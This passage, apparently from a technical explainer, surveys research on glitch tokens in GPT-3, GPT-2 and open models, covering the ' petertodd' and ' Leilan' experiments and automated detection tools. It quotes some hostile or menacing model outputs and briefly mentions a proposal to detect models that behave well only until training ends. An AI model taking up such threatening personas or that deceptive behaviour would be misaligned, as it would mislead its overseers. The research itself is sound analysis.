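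Researchers have also given models embeddings that belong to no token. In *Mapping the semantic void*, GPT-J defined invented embeddings as if they were words. Its definitions depended on each embedding's distance from the average embedding and repeated a few odd topics, such as holes, small flat yellowish-white things and people who are not members of the British royal family. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* extended the experiment to fifteen other open base models and got many of the same definitions, but did not explain the agreement. GPT-J gave the definition "A person who is a member of a group" even when the prompt had nothing between the quotation marks where the word should be.

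So a model given an embedding without a learned meaning still produces a definition, because the rest of the prompt calls for one. These experiments used base models and asked only for definitions, so they support the general idea that the model continues from the rest of the prompt, but they do not reproduce the insults.

### Why another token gets the highest score

Even if the model gets useful information at the odd token's position, it can repeat the string as a single token only by producing a hidden state that gives that token the highest score. For some embeddings, no such hidden state exists.

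This happens when an output embedding is a weighted average of others. Its score is then the same weighted average of their scores, and an average can't be higher than the highest value in it. In the earlier example with six tokens around a seventh at the origin, the seventh always scores 0, and at least one of the other six scores higher unless *h* is zero.

A LessWrong contributor looked for tokens in this position by trying random hidden states and recording which of the 50,257 tokens scored highest for each. Of these, 510 never came first, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 84 others from the original list of 133 weird tokens. When the contributor replaced the real embeddings with random ones, every token came first at least 16 times, so chance is unlikely to explain why 510 never did. But the other 48 weird tokens did come first for some hidden states. Something else must keep the model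 from writing them, perhaps because it rarely produces those hidden states. Another 425 tokens never came first but were not on the list.

A token can also score lower than a close neighbour, even when the hidden state equals its own embedding. In the forum example, after step 2, a hidden state equal to the embedding of " samz" gives " samz" a score of about 0.54 and " tobz" about 0.55, because the embedding of " tobz" points in nearly the same direction and is slightly longer. The model would therefore write " tobz" instead of " samz". In late February 2023, another contributor found real tokens with this property in GPT-2 and suspected that something similar explained "distribute", but had not checked this in the smallest GPT-2, where the prediction was "pioneer" or "pioneers".

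The same effect could explain why GPT-3 sometimes wrote one odd string in place of another. Rumbelow and Watkins found that asking for a Japanese token meaning roughly "dragon caller" could produce " Dragonbound", a string the model never repeated when asked to. The model could therefore write that text, but the output doesn't show which tokens it used, and it may have built the name from smaller ones.

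### Excuses and insults as lines of dialogue

When the model can't recognize the string, it can still process the request around it, such as "Please can you repeat back the string … to me?", which reads like one person talking to another. In ordinary writing, somebody who didn't catch the words replies "I can't hear you" or "I'm sorry, I didn't hear you." If the words made no sense, the reply may be "I don't know what you're talking about." In a story, a chat log or a forum argument, a person told to repeat something may well answer with an insult. Any of these replies could have a high probability once the expected answer, the string itself, is unavailable.

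Some of the answers read like scenes from a story. When asked to repeat "GoldMagikarp", davinci-instruct-beta wrote a line for "the computer" and a contradiction for "the user", both about " newcom". Asked for "SpaceEngineers", it wrote "It's 'slaught'," followed by "you say", and then had a voice repeat the words. Its answer for "MpServer" was "We are not amused", a line popularly attributed to Queen Victoria. The apologies that Rumbelow and Watkins got from the base models also read like lines from a story. One was "I'm sorry, but I can't do that. I'm not a magician."

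A LessWrong reviewer of *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* remarked that a person who meets an unfamiliar written symbol doesn't normally reply that nothing is fair in this world of madness. The reviewer also saw that the comparison might be unfair, because a person can see the lines and dots that make up the symbol, while a model has no access to the parts of a token. A person can also say that the symbol is new to them, but for a model, which has to produce a next token in every case, that admission is only one of the possible continuations.

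No one has yet directly tested the idea that the insults are likely lines of dialogue. A test could replace the odd token in the twelve requests with a blank, random characters or an invented embedding, and count the kinds of answer. If blanks drew insults about as often as "StreamerBot" did, the surrounding request would be enough to explain them. If blanks drew only apologies, the embedding of "StreamerBot" must have contributed to the insults. *Nokens a potential method of investigating glitch tokens* proposed a similar experiment with random embeddings in March 2023 but reported no results. The later experiments with invented embeddings asked for definitions instead.

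The closest thing to a control is the reader's prompt about a mysterious speaker, which contained no glitch tokens but still led text-davinci-003 to write a grand message. That was a single answer from a different model, though, and the prompt practically asked for grandeur. OpenAI no longer offers GPT-3, so nobody outside the company can now run the proper test on the model that produced the insults.

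### Why some models wrote "distribute" and others "disperse"

Several models replaced " SolidGoldMagikarp" with the same one or two wrong words however the request was worded, which suggests that its embedding held something usable. In the comments on the second post by Rumbelow and Watkins, the reader who had asked text-davinci-003 about " gmaxwell" also asked it for words associated with " SolidGoldMagikarp". The list began with "Disperse", "Allocate", "Circulate", "Divide" and "Spread", and continued with similar terms up to "Parcel Out". The model evidently processed the token much as it would process "distribute", and the token's embedding held no trace of the username.

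The same reader's other lists suggest that such meanings can be accidental. For " attRot", a label from a spaceflight game, the model gave words connected with mythology and gods. One run of "ÃÂ" produced "Oppression" and "Persecution", and a longer run produced "Missile" and "Defense". A likely explanation is that an embedding that training never fitted to its token may still resemble an ordinary word's embedding, or have a similar effect in later layers, and would then act like that word each time. This is a conjecture for GPT-3, because outsiders can't inspect its embeddings.

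Related models should therefore make the same mistake. An instruction-tuned model starts with all the weights of its base model, including the leftover values in unused embeddings, which the extra training should barely change. A base model trained from different random numbers would have different leftover values. The contributor to the Twitter thread who was matching models by their answers tested this with probabilities from OpenAI's interface. The prompt contained a request to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", followed by the words "The word is" and an opening quotation mark. The models gave these probabilities for "dis", the start of "disperse", and "dist", the start of "distribute".

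| Model | "dis" | "dist" |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (base) | 32.04% | 32.74% |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned from it) | 99.99% | under 0.000001% |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned from it) | 0.15% | 99.84% |
| davinci (an older base model) | 0.04% | 0.003% |

The base model gave the two words almost equal probabilities, and each tuned model settled on one of them. ChatGPT, which comes from the same base model, also settled on "distribute". The older davinci gave both words very low probabilities. A smaller tuned model, text-curie-001, also matched its base model, curie. It gave "Go" a probability of 11.9% as the start of its answer, curie gave it 2.8%, and every other base model gave it less than 0.01%.

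Other matches were weak or absent. The most likely first token from text-ada-001 was "Re", to which its presumed base model, ada, gave a probability of 0.30%, but the unrelated davinci gave it 0.20%. No base model stood out as a match for davinci-instruct-beta, which produced the insults. The wrong word can also vary within one model. In the experiment that produced "solid sectarian", text-davinci-003 answered "disperse" when the name had its usual leading space, although it normally wrote "distribute".

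Even the strong matches don't show that random starting values cause the substitutions. A tuned model inherits everything from its base model, including the effects of the training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the untrained embeddings. Isolating it would require training two models on the same text from different starting values and comparing the wrong words they produce.

The matching experiment came from a more ambitious proposal to use answers to unfamiliar inputs to tell apart models that behave alike on familiar ones. The hope was to detect, early in training, a model that would behave well only until training ended. Recognizing two descendants of code-davinci-002 is much easier, and commenters pointed out that the wrong words might reflect meaningless differences between models rather than how they would act.

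### Different answers to the same request at temperature 0

*SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* offers a guess about why the odd tokens made answers vary at temperature 0. A model with no basis for choosing a continuation may give several almost equal scores, so small rounding errors can determine which one it picks.

Rounding makes the order of additions matter. A computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1000 + 4 to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1000 + 8, which it rounds to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model adds a great many numbers for each token.

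Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued in 2025 that the remaining variation usually comes from other people's requests. A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its long sums. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. Programmers often blamed the variation on chips that do many calculations at once and combine the results in whatever order they finish. But when the AI company's engineers multiplied the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times on a graphics chip, they got exactly the same result each time.

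Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3, an open model, a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers made the order of the sums independent of the batch, all thousand responses were the same. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42, even after some improvements.

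*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, also from 2025, found that the number and version of the graphics chips can change answers too.

OpenAI hasn't said how its servers handled GPT-3's requests in 2023, so the batch explanation for GPT-3 is an inference from newer systems. It would explain the small shifts in the scores but not an answer such as "You are a banana." GPT-3's two answers for " guiActiveUn", "You are a banana" and "You are not a robot", first differ at the third word, so "a" and "not" must have had almost the same score there. A near-tie of this kind was measured in code-davinci-002, with 32.04% for "dis" and 32.74% for "dist".

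However, glitch tokens do not always produce near-ties. The probabilities of 99.99% and 99.84% in the two tuned models are too high for rounding to change the answer. In the matching experiment, davinci-instruct-beta's most likely first token after the same request had a probability of only 22.75%, so the original guess of "maximum uncertainty" fits that model better than the others. Variation at temperature 0 does not by itself show that a prompt is unusual, since even a question about Feynman produced 80 different answers.

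### Whether developers really excluded the strings

The explanation so far requires that the tokens were very rare in training, but not that developers discarded the web pages they came from. *A new class of glitch tokens* considers that unlikely for most of the tokens.

Part of the post's evidence comes from word fragments left over from token merging. The token "ortunately", the end of "fortunately" and "unfortunately", behaved like a glitch token in GPT-2. No developer would filter out those words, but the ending hardly ever appears as a separate token. The token " volunte" is also part of a longer word, but it appears separately more often and did not behave like a glitch token.

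The post's other examples concern the usernames. GPT-2 followed "TheNitromeFan" and a blank line with a remark about the history of "this subreddit", as if writing a Reddit post. If GPT-2 associates the name with Reddit, the name must have appeared in its training data. But the post doesn't test invented usernames, which GPT-2 might continue in the same way.

*Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* counted how many of OpenWebText's files contain each token, and the rarest tokens overlap heavily with the known glitch tokens. Many of these do occur in a few files, but the gradient calculation shows why that may be too few to train them properly. A token that is the correct answer five times gets five steps upwards, but also a tiny step downwards at every other position in the text. The two roughly balance when the model predicts the token about as rarely as it occurs. Five appearances also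 give the model very little opportunity to learn how to read the token.

In some cases, exclusion is the better explanation. Land and Bartolo found that the tab and carriage return characters look untrained in GPT-2. Both are common in raw text, so the developers probably removed them before training. OpenWebText can't show what was in GPT-3's training text, because it only approximates GPT-2's and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a different collection. A name that appears in a few of GPT-2's documents could be missing from GPT-3's, or the other way round.

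*A new class of glitch tokens* also suggests that glitch tokens help prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a model trains on new material. The author describes this as an overall impression and leaves the argument for a later post. The gradient calculation provides no evidence of such a benefit.

Neither rarity nor exclusion explains ".[", which may be a different kind of failure. The requests put quotation marks directly around the string, and GPT-2's tokenizer can merge neighbouring punctuation marks, so the model may have received a different token from the one being tested.

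## April 2023 to January 2024: the token that seemed to have a hostile character

The answers to " petertodd", entry 37444 in GPT-3's vocabulary, seemed to keep the same gloomy tone through hundreds of runs. That consistency is harder to blame on an embedding without a learned meaning than a single insult or wrong word is. The token had already produced the sentence about nothing being fair in this world of madness. Matthew Watkins kept testing it for months and published the results in April as *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023).

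The string is the GitHub and Reddit username of the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd. Watkins and Rumbelow had identified him in *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology*. What GPT-3 wrote about the token is not evidence about him. Watkins opens his post with a similar warning, and keeps the leading space and quotation marks throughout to show that he means the token. Todd's reaction on Twitter was relaxed.

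### What the models wrote about " petertodd"

Watkins tested the base model davinci and two instruction-tuned models, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003. For most prompts, he published 250 answers at temperature 0.7, as well as answers at temperature 0. Where he thought it appropriate, he also included controls with randomly selected tokens.

When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta "So what's the deal with" the token, the model often answered as if he had asked about another word, most commonly "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" or "neoliberalism". Its poems about the token were mostly about rage, decay, death and the end of the world, though a smaller number were loving, aimless or about cryptocurrency. Watkins also had the model continue "This is the tale of petertodd and". He calls the wish to conquer or destroy the world the dominant theme of these stories, but by his own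 count it came up in almost 20% of them.

He also asked which character from a book, film or series was most closely related to the token. The table gives the most frequent answers, with davinci-instruct-beta's counts out of 250.

| Setting | davinci-instruct-beta | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| The Bible | Satan (75) | Melchizedek |
| Harry Potter | Voldemort (89) | Severus Snape |
| Shakespeare | Iago (78) | Prospero |
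| Star Wars | Darth Sidious (93) | C-3PO |
| The Simpsons | Mr Burns (47) | Comic Book Guy |
| Tarot cards | The Tower (142) | The Hermit |

Davinci-instruct-beta didn't always give the best-known names. Harry Potter and Frodo don't appear in the published lists for their own books, while Sauron came first for *The Lord of the Rings*. But the top three Hindu deities were Shiva, Vishnu and Brahma, which looks more like a list of famous gods than a choice of villains. The post gives no comparable counts for other tokens or names, so these figures alone can't show how often the model would have named a villain anyway.

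The answers from text-davinci-003 were much milder. When Watkins had the models complete "petertodd is the archetype of" at temperature 0, davinci and davinci-instruct-beta described an anti-hero, while text-davinci-003 described a hero. Watkins thinks training on people's ratings caused this change. But text-davinci-003 came from a different base model, code-davinci-002, which may never have had the same associations with the token.

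### " Leilan" as the opposite

When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 for a poem about " petertodd", it usually wrote about something else. Of 2,000 poems, 1,042 mentioned "Leilan", 488 "Pyrrha" and 485 "Skydragon". Only 12 mentioned "petertodd" (0.6%, not the 6% printed in the post). Leilan and Skydragon are also glitch tokens, from the game Puzzle & Dragons.

All three models often described " Leilan" as a goddess. When Watkins ran the prompt "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times on each, "goddess" appeared in 93% of answers from text-davinci-003, 67% from davinci-instruct-beta and 43% from davinci. Yet no traditional mythology has a goddess called Leilan, and the game's character is linked to fire, while many of the answers mentioned motherhood and fertility. Watkins suggests that the models combined the game with writing about Tell Leilan, an ancient city in Syria whose people would have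 worshipped the goddess Ishtar. If so, the influence of that writing varied widely between models, since 87% of text-davinci-003's answers mentioned Mesopotamia, but only 6% of davinci's and 1% of davinci-instruct-beta's did.

Prompts that named both tokens often led to stories about twin gods of light and darkness who had fallen out. Watkins came to see " Leilan" as a kind of inverse of " petertodd". In the sequel, *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), he reports asking davinci for a folktale about a duck and one of the tokens. The " petertodd" stories might include the Devil or a duck that suffers for all eternity, while the " Leilan" stories were more likely to be about a little girl who nurses a wounded duck back to health. The requests were otherwise the same, which suggests that the tokens caused the difference, but Watkins gives no counts.

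Shortly before OpenAI withdrew GPT-3, he tested the changes of subject more systematically. He combined 96 ways of making a request with 48 kinds of text, from psalms to dad jokes, and recorded the five most likely next tokens after the words "Sure, here is a … about" in each of the 4,608 prompts. " Skydragon" and " Leilan" each accounted for about 22% of the probability shared among the top five, and " Pyrrha" for 11%. Their true probabilities were roughly half as high, because the top five together held only about half of the total probability. The replacement also depended on the wording of the request. A beautiful psalm tended to be about Leilan, while a warning requested as part of an evil plan for world domination was about Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics.

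### How a token can have a mood but no usable meaning

If a token appears only a few times in the training text, the model can learn what sort of text surrounds it without learning what it stands for or how to spell it.

Suppose that three posts mentioning samz survived the clean-up of the invented forum, and that they accuse him of cheating, spamming and boasting. Suppose also that an embedding has three numbers. The first makes all hostile words more likely, and the other two distinguish one accusation from another. The three posts might adjust the embedding by (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which add up to (3, 0, 0). The hostility has accumulated and the details have cancelled out, so the token now makes any hostile word more likely but gives the model no facts about samz.

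A LessWrong commenter similarly suggested that the embedding of " petertodd" might be something like "antagonist" minus "protagonist". Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "woman" leaves a direction that isn't a word but makes other words more feminine. Watkins proposes in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* that GPT-3 had learned directions for at least two archetypes, a trickster or shadow figure and a great mother, and that the two tokens happened to point along them. He compares the effect to a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add inside a model to push its text towards a subject such as weddings.

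A footnote suggests that the hostility came from Todd's heated disputes about Bitcoin and from people attacking him online. That would be enough to produce a faint association with quarrels. The model would need some way of representing hostile text, which it already needs to predict arguments on the web, but not a stored archetype. Nobody outside OpenAI could check either explanation without access to GPT-3's embeddings.

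Some evidence suggests that related models had learned where the username occurs. A commenter on the sequel ran an automatic search for prompts that would make GPT-2 write " petertodd", excluding prompts that contained the token itself. One prompt it found contained " gmaxwell", the other Bitcoin developer's username, and another contained "maxwell". GPT-2 continued both with what looked like chat about Bitcoin's technical workings, and these continuations weren't hostile.

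### Faint associations, leading prompts and selected answers

If faint associations produced the dark tone, it should persist across different prompts and disappear when a similar name replaces the token. If the prompts produced it by asking for a character, any unfamiliar name should produce it too. If Watkins mainly selected striking answers, the pattern should fade once someone counts all the answers.

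The best test of the token's own effect measured how often answers mentioned artificial intelligence, not how hostile they were. Watkins asked text-davinci-003 three questions about " petertodd", then asked them again with the invented name "petertogg" and with the glitch token " gmaxwell" in its place. The table shows the counts.

| Question | petertodd | petertogg | gmaxwell |
|---|---|---|---|
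| Tell me something reassuring about … | about 15% | none | none |
| What do you get when you cross … with language? | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
| What do you get if you allowed … to steer human civilisation? | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |

The questions were the same for all three names, so they can't account for differences this large. A faint association with Bitcoin doesn't explain the differences well either, since " gmaxwell" has almost the same background. Most of the AI systems in the reassuring answers were called Proteus, and almost a quarter of the answers about civilization mentioned Ultron. Perhaps the model was processing the token as one of these names, much as it processed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", and wrote about robots because it associated them with that name. Watkins's post reports no similar comparison for the villains and dark poems from davinci-instruct-beta,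 though his files of answers may contain the controls needed for one.

Prompting contributed much more to the most menacing passages. In one test, davinci continued a sentence about " petertodd" as an astronomical object with two odd remarks, one about trying to make it do something "it doesn't want to" and one calling it a self-modifying loop. When Watkins added both remarks to the prompt and ran it again, the model produced long series of boasts and threats. Watkins said some of them sounded like someone trying to drive the reader mad. Many of the lines are familiar, including a group that closely follows the speech in *The Terminator* about a machine that feels no pity, remorse or fear. A LessWrong commenter also recognized jokes about the actor Chuck Norris with the name changed. Once a prompt contains a few boasts about somebody, the model is likely to continue with more.

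The interviews have the same weakness. Watkins asked davinci to speak as "the deity" or as an arrogant "linguistic entity" that had surfaced inside a language model, and he concedes that the second result "is not that surprising". For " Leilan" he automated the interviews by having GPT-4 ask the questions. GPT-3 received an introduction stating that researchers associated the token with compassion, lunar goddesses and the protection of children, and suggesting that it had become linked to an archetype. Because the introduction had already suggested a gentle goddess, her appearance in the answers is hardly evidence that the token's embedding encoded one.

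The interviews filled more than 6,000 pages. Watkins found "coherence of character" in the passages he had read, but he also wondered whether he was seeing a pattern that wasn't there. When he ran the same program on GPT-3.5 models, which split the name into different tokens, the character "noticeably disintegrated". Both the tokens and the models had changed, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference. Giving davinci the same introduction with an ordinary name in place of " Leilan" would have been a better test.

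Watkins published complete sets of answers, including 400 unedited poems by davinci-instruct-beta, so the evidence for the gloomy tone isn't limited to selected quotations. But the exact wording of the famous sentence about the world of madness depended on a near-tie between letters. In December 2023 Watkins retraced the sentence letter by letter in a slightly changed version of the model. After "this world of ma", the four most likely next letters were K, N, D and G, with 25%, 25%, 22% and 20% of the probability among the top five. The D leads to "madness". When the model chose N, it wrote "Nothing is fair in this world of manipulation", which is also bleak.

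The token probably pushed davinci-instruct-beta towards dark subjects, but the size of the effect is unclear because Watkins reported no matching figures for other tokens. The token seemed like a person with plans and grudges mostly because prompts supplied a speaker, a plot or a list of boasts.

### Dragons and gods in GPT-2

In a plainer case of a token with a recurring theme, another LessWrong user prompted the smallest version of GPT-2 with only the token " Leilan". The model responded with long lists of names such as "Blazing Goddess of Power, Kali" and "Heavenly Guide Suzaku, Leilan". The tokens " Dragonbound", "aterasu" and " TAMADRA" had the same effect, alone or together. Most of the names are characters from games and mythology, but one list moves on to titles of computer games that begin with "Super".

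This user also ran a retrained version of the largest GPT-2 200 times on " Leilan" alone and 200 times on the four tokens together, and reported the same kind of result every time. The retraining had removed Bitcoin from the model's answers to " petertodd" but had not removed the dragons.

The likely source is a set of garbled files from Puzzle & Dragons, which, according to *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, a reader found in a public part of the text used to build the tokenizer. A model that had seen " Leilan" mostly in such files would be likely to continue with more of the same names. These lists don't resemble a personality, but when a prompt asks for a poem instead of a list, the same association with gods and dragons may produce a goddess who speaks in her own voice.

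### What nobody can rerun

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. Researchers can still recount the themes in the saved answers, but they can't run new controls with other names. Some results had already changed by then. In early 2023, davinci-instruct-beta answered "?????-?????-" with the same crude insult every time at temperature 0. By late December, it repeated the string in 97 runs out of 100 and produced the insult in the other three. Watkins suspected that further training had caused the change, while a commenter suggested that changes in OpenAI's hardware or software might have shifted the scores.

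He also revised his view of the February 2023 ChatGPT patch. He now thought OpenAI had probably simply moved ChatGPT to a model with a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, in which " petertodd" was no longer a single token.

Watkins later tried the two tokens on open models in *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J*. He ran each of three prompts 250 times on the smallest GPT-2, the largest GPT-2 and GPT-J, and had three chatbots summarize the answers. The contrast between the tokens was weaker than before, and the answers were much less hostile. They often described " petertodd" as a male leader or an ordinary man, and " Leilan" as a mother, queen or goddess. A separate prompt for lists of associated words produced more of the negative associations and some related to Bitcoin.

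This is only a partial replication. The three main prompts already called the tokens "archetypes", and one asked what the pair represented "respectively", which invites a contrast. The post reports no control names, although "Peter" and "Todd" are men's names and a model may learn some of a token's spelling. The chatbots also gave conflicting readings of the same answers from the smallest GPT-2. Claude Opus linked " petertodd" to kings and authority and " Leilan" to a supporting role, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 linked " Leilan" to kings and established power and " petertodd" to disruption.

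Commenters on both earlier posts recommended larger open models such as Meta's Llama, where researchers can insert random embeddings or add a token and leave it untrained. If random embeddings also produced consistent villains, a history of online quarrels would not be necessary to explain the " petertodd" character. The commenters reported no results from this test. One of them tried " ForCanBeConverted", a glitch token in the newer vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and got formulaic stories in which the token became a different word each time, such as "impossible" or "innovate", with no recurring character.

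## 2024 to 2026: finding and counting under-trained tokens

In 2023, researchers searched for glitch tokens by asking GPT-3 and ChatGPT to repeat strings and sorting the failures by hand, which was slow. In 2024, Land and Bartolo published a largely automatic procedure for models with public weights and tried it on 24 of them. It ranks the tokens in a model's vocabulary by how untrained their embeddings look, then tests the top 2% with prompts.

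### Ranking a vocabulary by its embeddings

Some vocabulary entries can't cause trouble in practice because no text ever produces them. To find these unreachable entries, the program turns each entry into text, tokenizes that text, and checks whether it gets the original entry back. Cohere's Command R models have more than 1,400 unreachable emoji entries. The program sets aside unreachable entries and those that contain only some of a character's bytes, because it can't build a suitable test prompt for them.

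For the remaining entries, the ranking uses the fact that training pushes the output embeddings of absent tokens in a common direction. Land and Bartolo start with entries that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later. They average the output embeddings of these *n* entries to get a reference *r*:

*r* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *u*ⱼ.

They then compare the output embedding *u*ᵢ of every entry with this reference, using the cosine distance:

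*C*ᵢ = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *r*) / (‖*u*ᵢ‖ ‖*r*‖).

Here ‖*u*‖ is the length of an embedding, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The distance is 0 if two embeddings point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Entries closer to the reference look less trained.

In the invented forum, suppose the developers know that " tobz" is unused and want to check the other two entries. They use the output embedding of " tobz" after two training steps, (−0.40, −0.65), as the reference. The cosine distance from this reference is about 0.015 for " samz", at (−0.27, −0.68), and about 2.00 for " same", at (0.77, 1.43). The program would flag " samz" but not " same".

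For models with separate input and output tables, a simpler measure is the length of the input embedding, which is usually small for a token absent from the training data. This measure needs no reference entries, but it depends on how the developers applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings instead. Version 1.7 used it, and its untrained tokens have input embeddings of near-zero length.

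They also tried more complicated measures, such as subtracting the average of all embeddings first, but these made little difference. For Command R, four versions of the output measure led to between 301 and 309 confirmed tokens.

### Testing the candidates

A token with an unusual embedding may still behave normally, so the program tests each candidate with three prompts that make any normal token very likely to come next. One introduces a device that repeats its input exactly and shows the token copied 19 times. Another asks an assistant what the token means, after an example in which the assistant begins its answer by quoting the unfamiliar word. The third repeats the token over and over. The model writes three tokens after each prompt, and the program records the highest probability the model gave the candidate at any of those nine positions. If this is below 1%, Land and Bartolo count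 the token as confirmed.

To check how well the embedding-based ranking predicts behaviour, the researchers ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable entries in OLMo 1.7 and confirmed that 191 were under-trained. Testing only the top 2% of the ranking, 993 entries, had already found 175 of these, or about 92%. Most of the 993 candidates passed the test, however, so the ranking is more useful for choosing which tokens to test than for identifying faulty ones.

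The test can also misclassify tokens. A model strongly biased toward English may translate a foreign token instead of copying it, which can make a well-trained token look faulty. A token that gets a probability of 5% after 19 copies is clearly faulty, but it isn't counted because the threshold is 1%. Land and Bartolo chose a strict threshold to find the most reliable cases, so their counts are deliberately low.

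| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 (largest) | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The two models from Google's Gemma family have the same vocabulary, but the smaller one has about four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens, so the model's training matters as well as its vocabulary. Among the Llama 2 models, the 70-billion-parameter version has more confirmed tokens than the 7-billion-parameter one (32 compared with 20), so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The count for Qwen1.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, may be too low, because more than four in five of its candidates failed the test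 and there were probably others below the 2% cutoff.

Few of the confirmed tokens are usernames. In Gemma, many contain "ſ", a form of the letter s that German printers once used, and several are translations of "stock photos". StarCoder2's token "Ostschwizertütsch" came from a list of solutions to a Swiss German word game.

### Seven models and five kinds of wrong answer

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) identified glitch tokens from models' answers instead of their embeddings. The researchers tested seven models: OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. The models use three vocabularies with a total of 182,517 entries. The researchers asked each model to repeat every entry in its vocabulary, spell it with hyphens between the letters and give its length. They counted an entry as a glitch token if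 the model failed any of the three tasks, and found 7,895 in all.

Three of the researchers read the answers independently and agreed on five classes. The table shows each class's lowest and highest share of the failures across the seven models.

| Class | Example | Share when repeating | Share when spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | "wurden" became "werden" (Llama 2 13B) | 2–27% | 26–47% |
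| Claimed inability | GPT-4 refused to repeat a slur | 0–1% | 0–3% |
| Unrelated completion | " davidjl" became "justice" (GPT-3.5) | 1–16% | 3–18% |
| Repeating the question or asking for clarification | GPT-4 asked for the string after receiving "ContainerGap" | 16–28% | 18–35% |
| Random characters | "]!=" became "]=!=" (GPT-4) | 30–80% | 8–47% |

For the length task, every failure was simply a wrong number, which the researchers counted as an unrelated completion.

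Random characters were the most common result when the models repeated strings, but this class covers only entries with no letters, such as punctuation or digits. Such entries were nearly half of GPT-4's glitch tokens but about 5% of those in the smaller Llama 2, where the largest group contained accented or other non-English characters. The mix of wrong answers therefore depends partly on the model's vocabulary.

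Many of the 7,895 tokens can't have been rare in training. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text, on average, in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. They take this as a sign of how serious the problem is. It also suggests that the three tasks catch many tokens that aren't under-trained, because tokens that make up that much of ordinary text are mostly common ones. One example from Vicuna is "doesn", the beginning of "doesn't", which the model spelled as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n", perhaps influenced by the word "hyphens" in the request.

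Glitch tokens also vary between models with the same vocabulary. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared 1,827 of them, an overlap of 65%, but the two Llama 2 models overlapped by only 34%.

The glitch tokens tended to form groups in embedding space, so Li and colleagues built GlitchHunter, a search tool that divides the vocabulary into clusters of neighbouring tokens and keeps the clusters where a sample of tokens fails. The search took about a fifth of the time needed to test every token.

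### Searching for the model's uncertainty

GlitchMiner, a later tool, doesn't assume that glitch tokens have unusual embeddings. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, assumed instead that a glitch token leaves the model unsure what to write. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a token and supplies the beginning of the answer, up to an opening quotation mark. A normal token should then be almost certain to come next. The researchers measure uncertainty as entropy, which for a token *t* is

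*H*(*t*) = −Σᵥ *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ,

where *p*ᵥ is the probability of vocabulary entry *v* coming next. If one entry has all the probability, the entropy is 0. If four entries have 25% each, it is about 1.39.

Calculating the entropy for every token would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary. GlitchMiner avoids this by starting from one token, the pivot, and estimating the entropy of its neighbours. It first calculates the gradient ∇*H*, which shows how small changes to the pivot's embedding would affect its entropy. For a neighbour *t* of the pivot *c*, with input embeddings *e*ₜ and *e*꜀, the estimate is

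*H*(*t*) ≈ *H*(*c*) + ∇*H*(*c*) · (*e*ₜ − *e*꜀).

Suppose the pivot has an entropy of 2.0 and a gradient of (0.5, −1.0), and a neighbour's embedding differs from the pivot's by (0.2, −0.1). The estimate for the neighbour is 2.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.2. The estimate works only over short distances, so the program calculates it for just the 32 nearest untested tokens. It picks the eight with the highest estimates, tests them and measures their actual entropy. The one with the highest entropy becomes the next pivot.

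The researchers counted a candidate as a glitch token only if it was not the model's first choice in any of their three repetition prompts. They compared the tools by how many glitch tokens each found in its first 2,000 tests.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo's ranking | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
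| Average of ten models | 83.0 | 885.6 | 980.1 |

On average, GlitchMiner found about 11% more glitch tokens than Land and Bartolo's ranking, with the biggest gain on Llama 2. The ranking did slightly better on Qwen2.5 and was ahead by 664 to 568 after the first 1,000 tests on Llama 3.1. GlitchHunter did badly, although Li and colleagues had reported that up to 99% of the tokens it flagged were real glitch tokens. The two results aren't directly comparable because Li and colleagues counted any failure to repeat a string, spell it or give its length, which is a much easier standard to meet.

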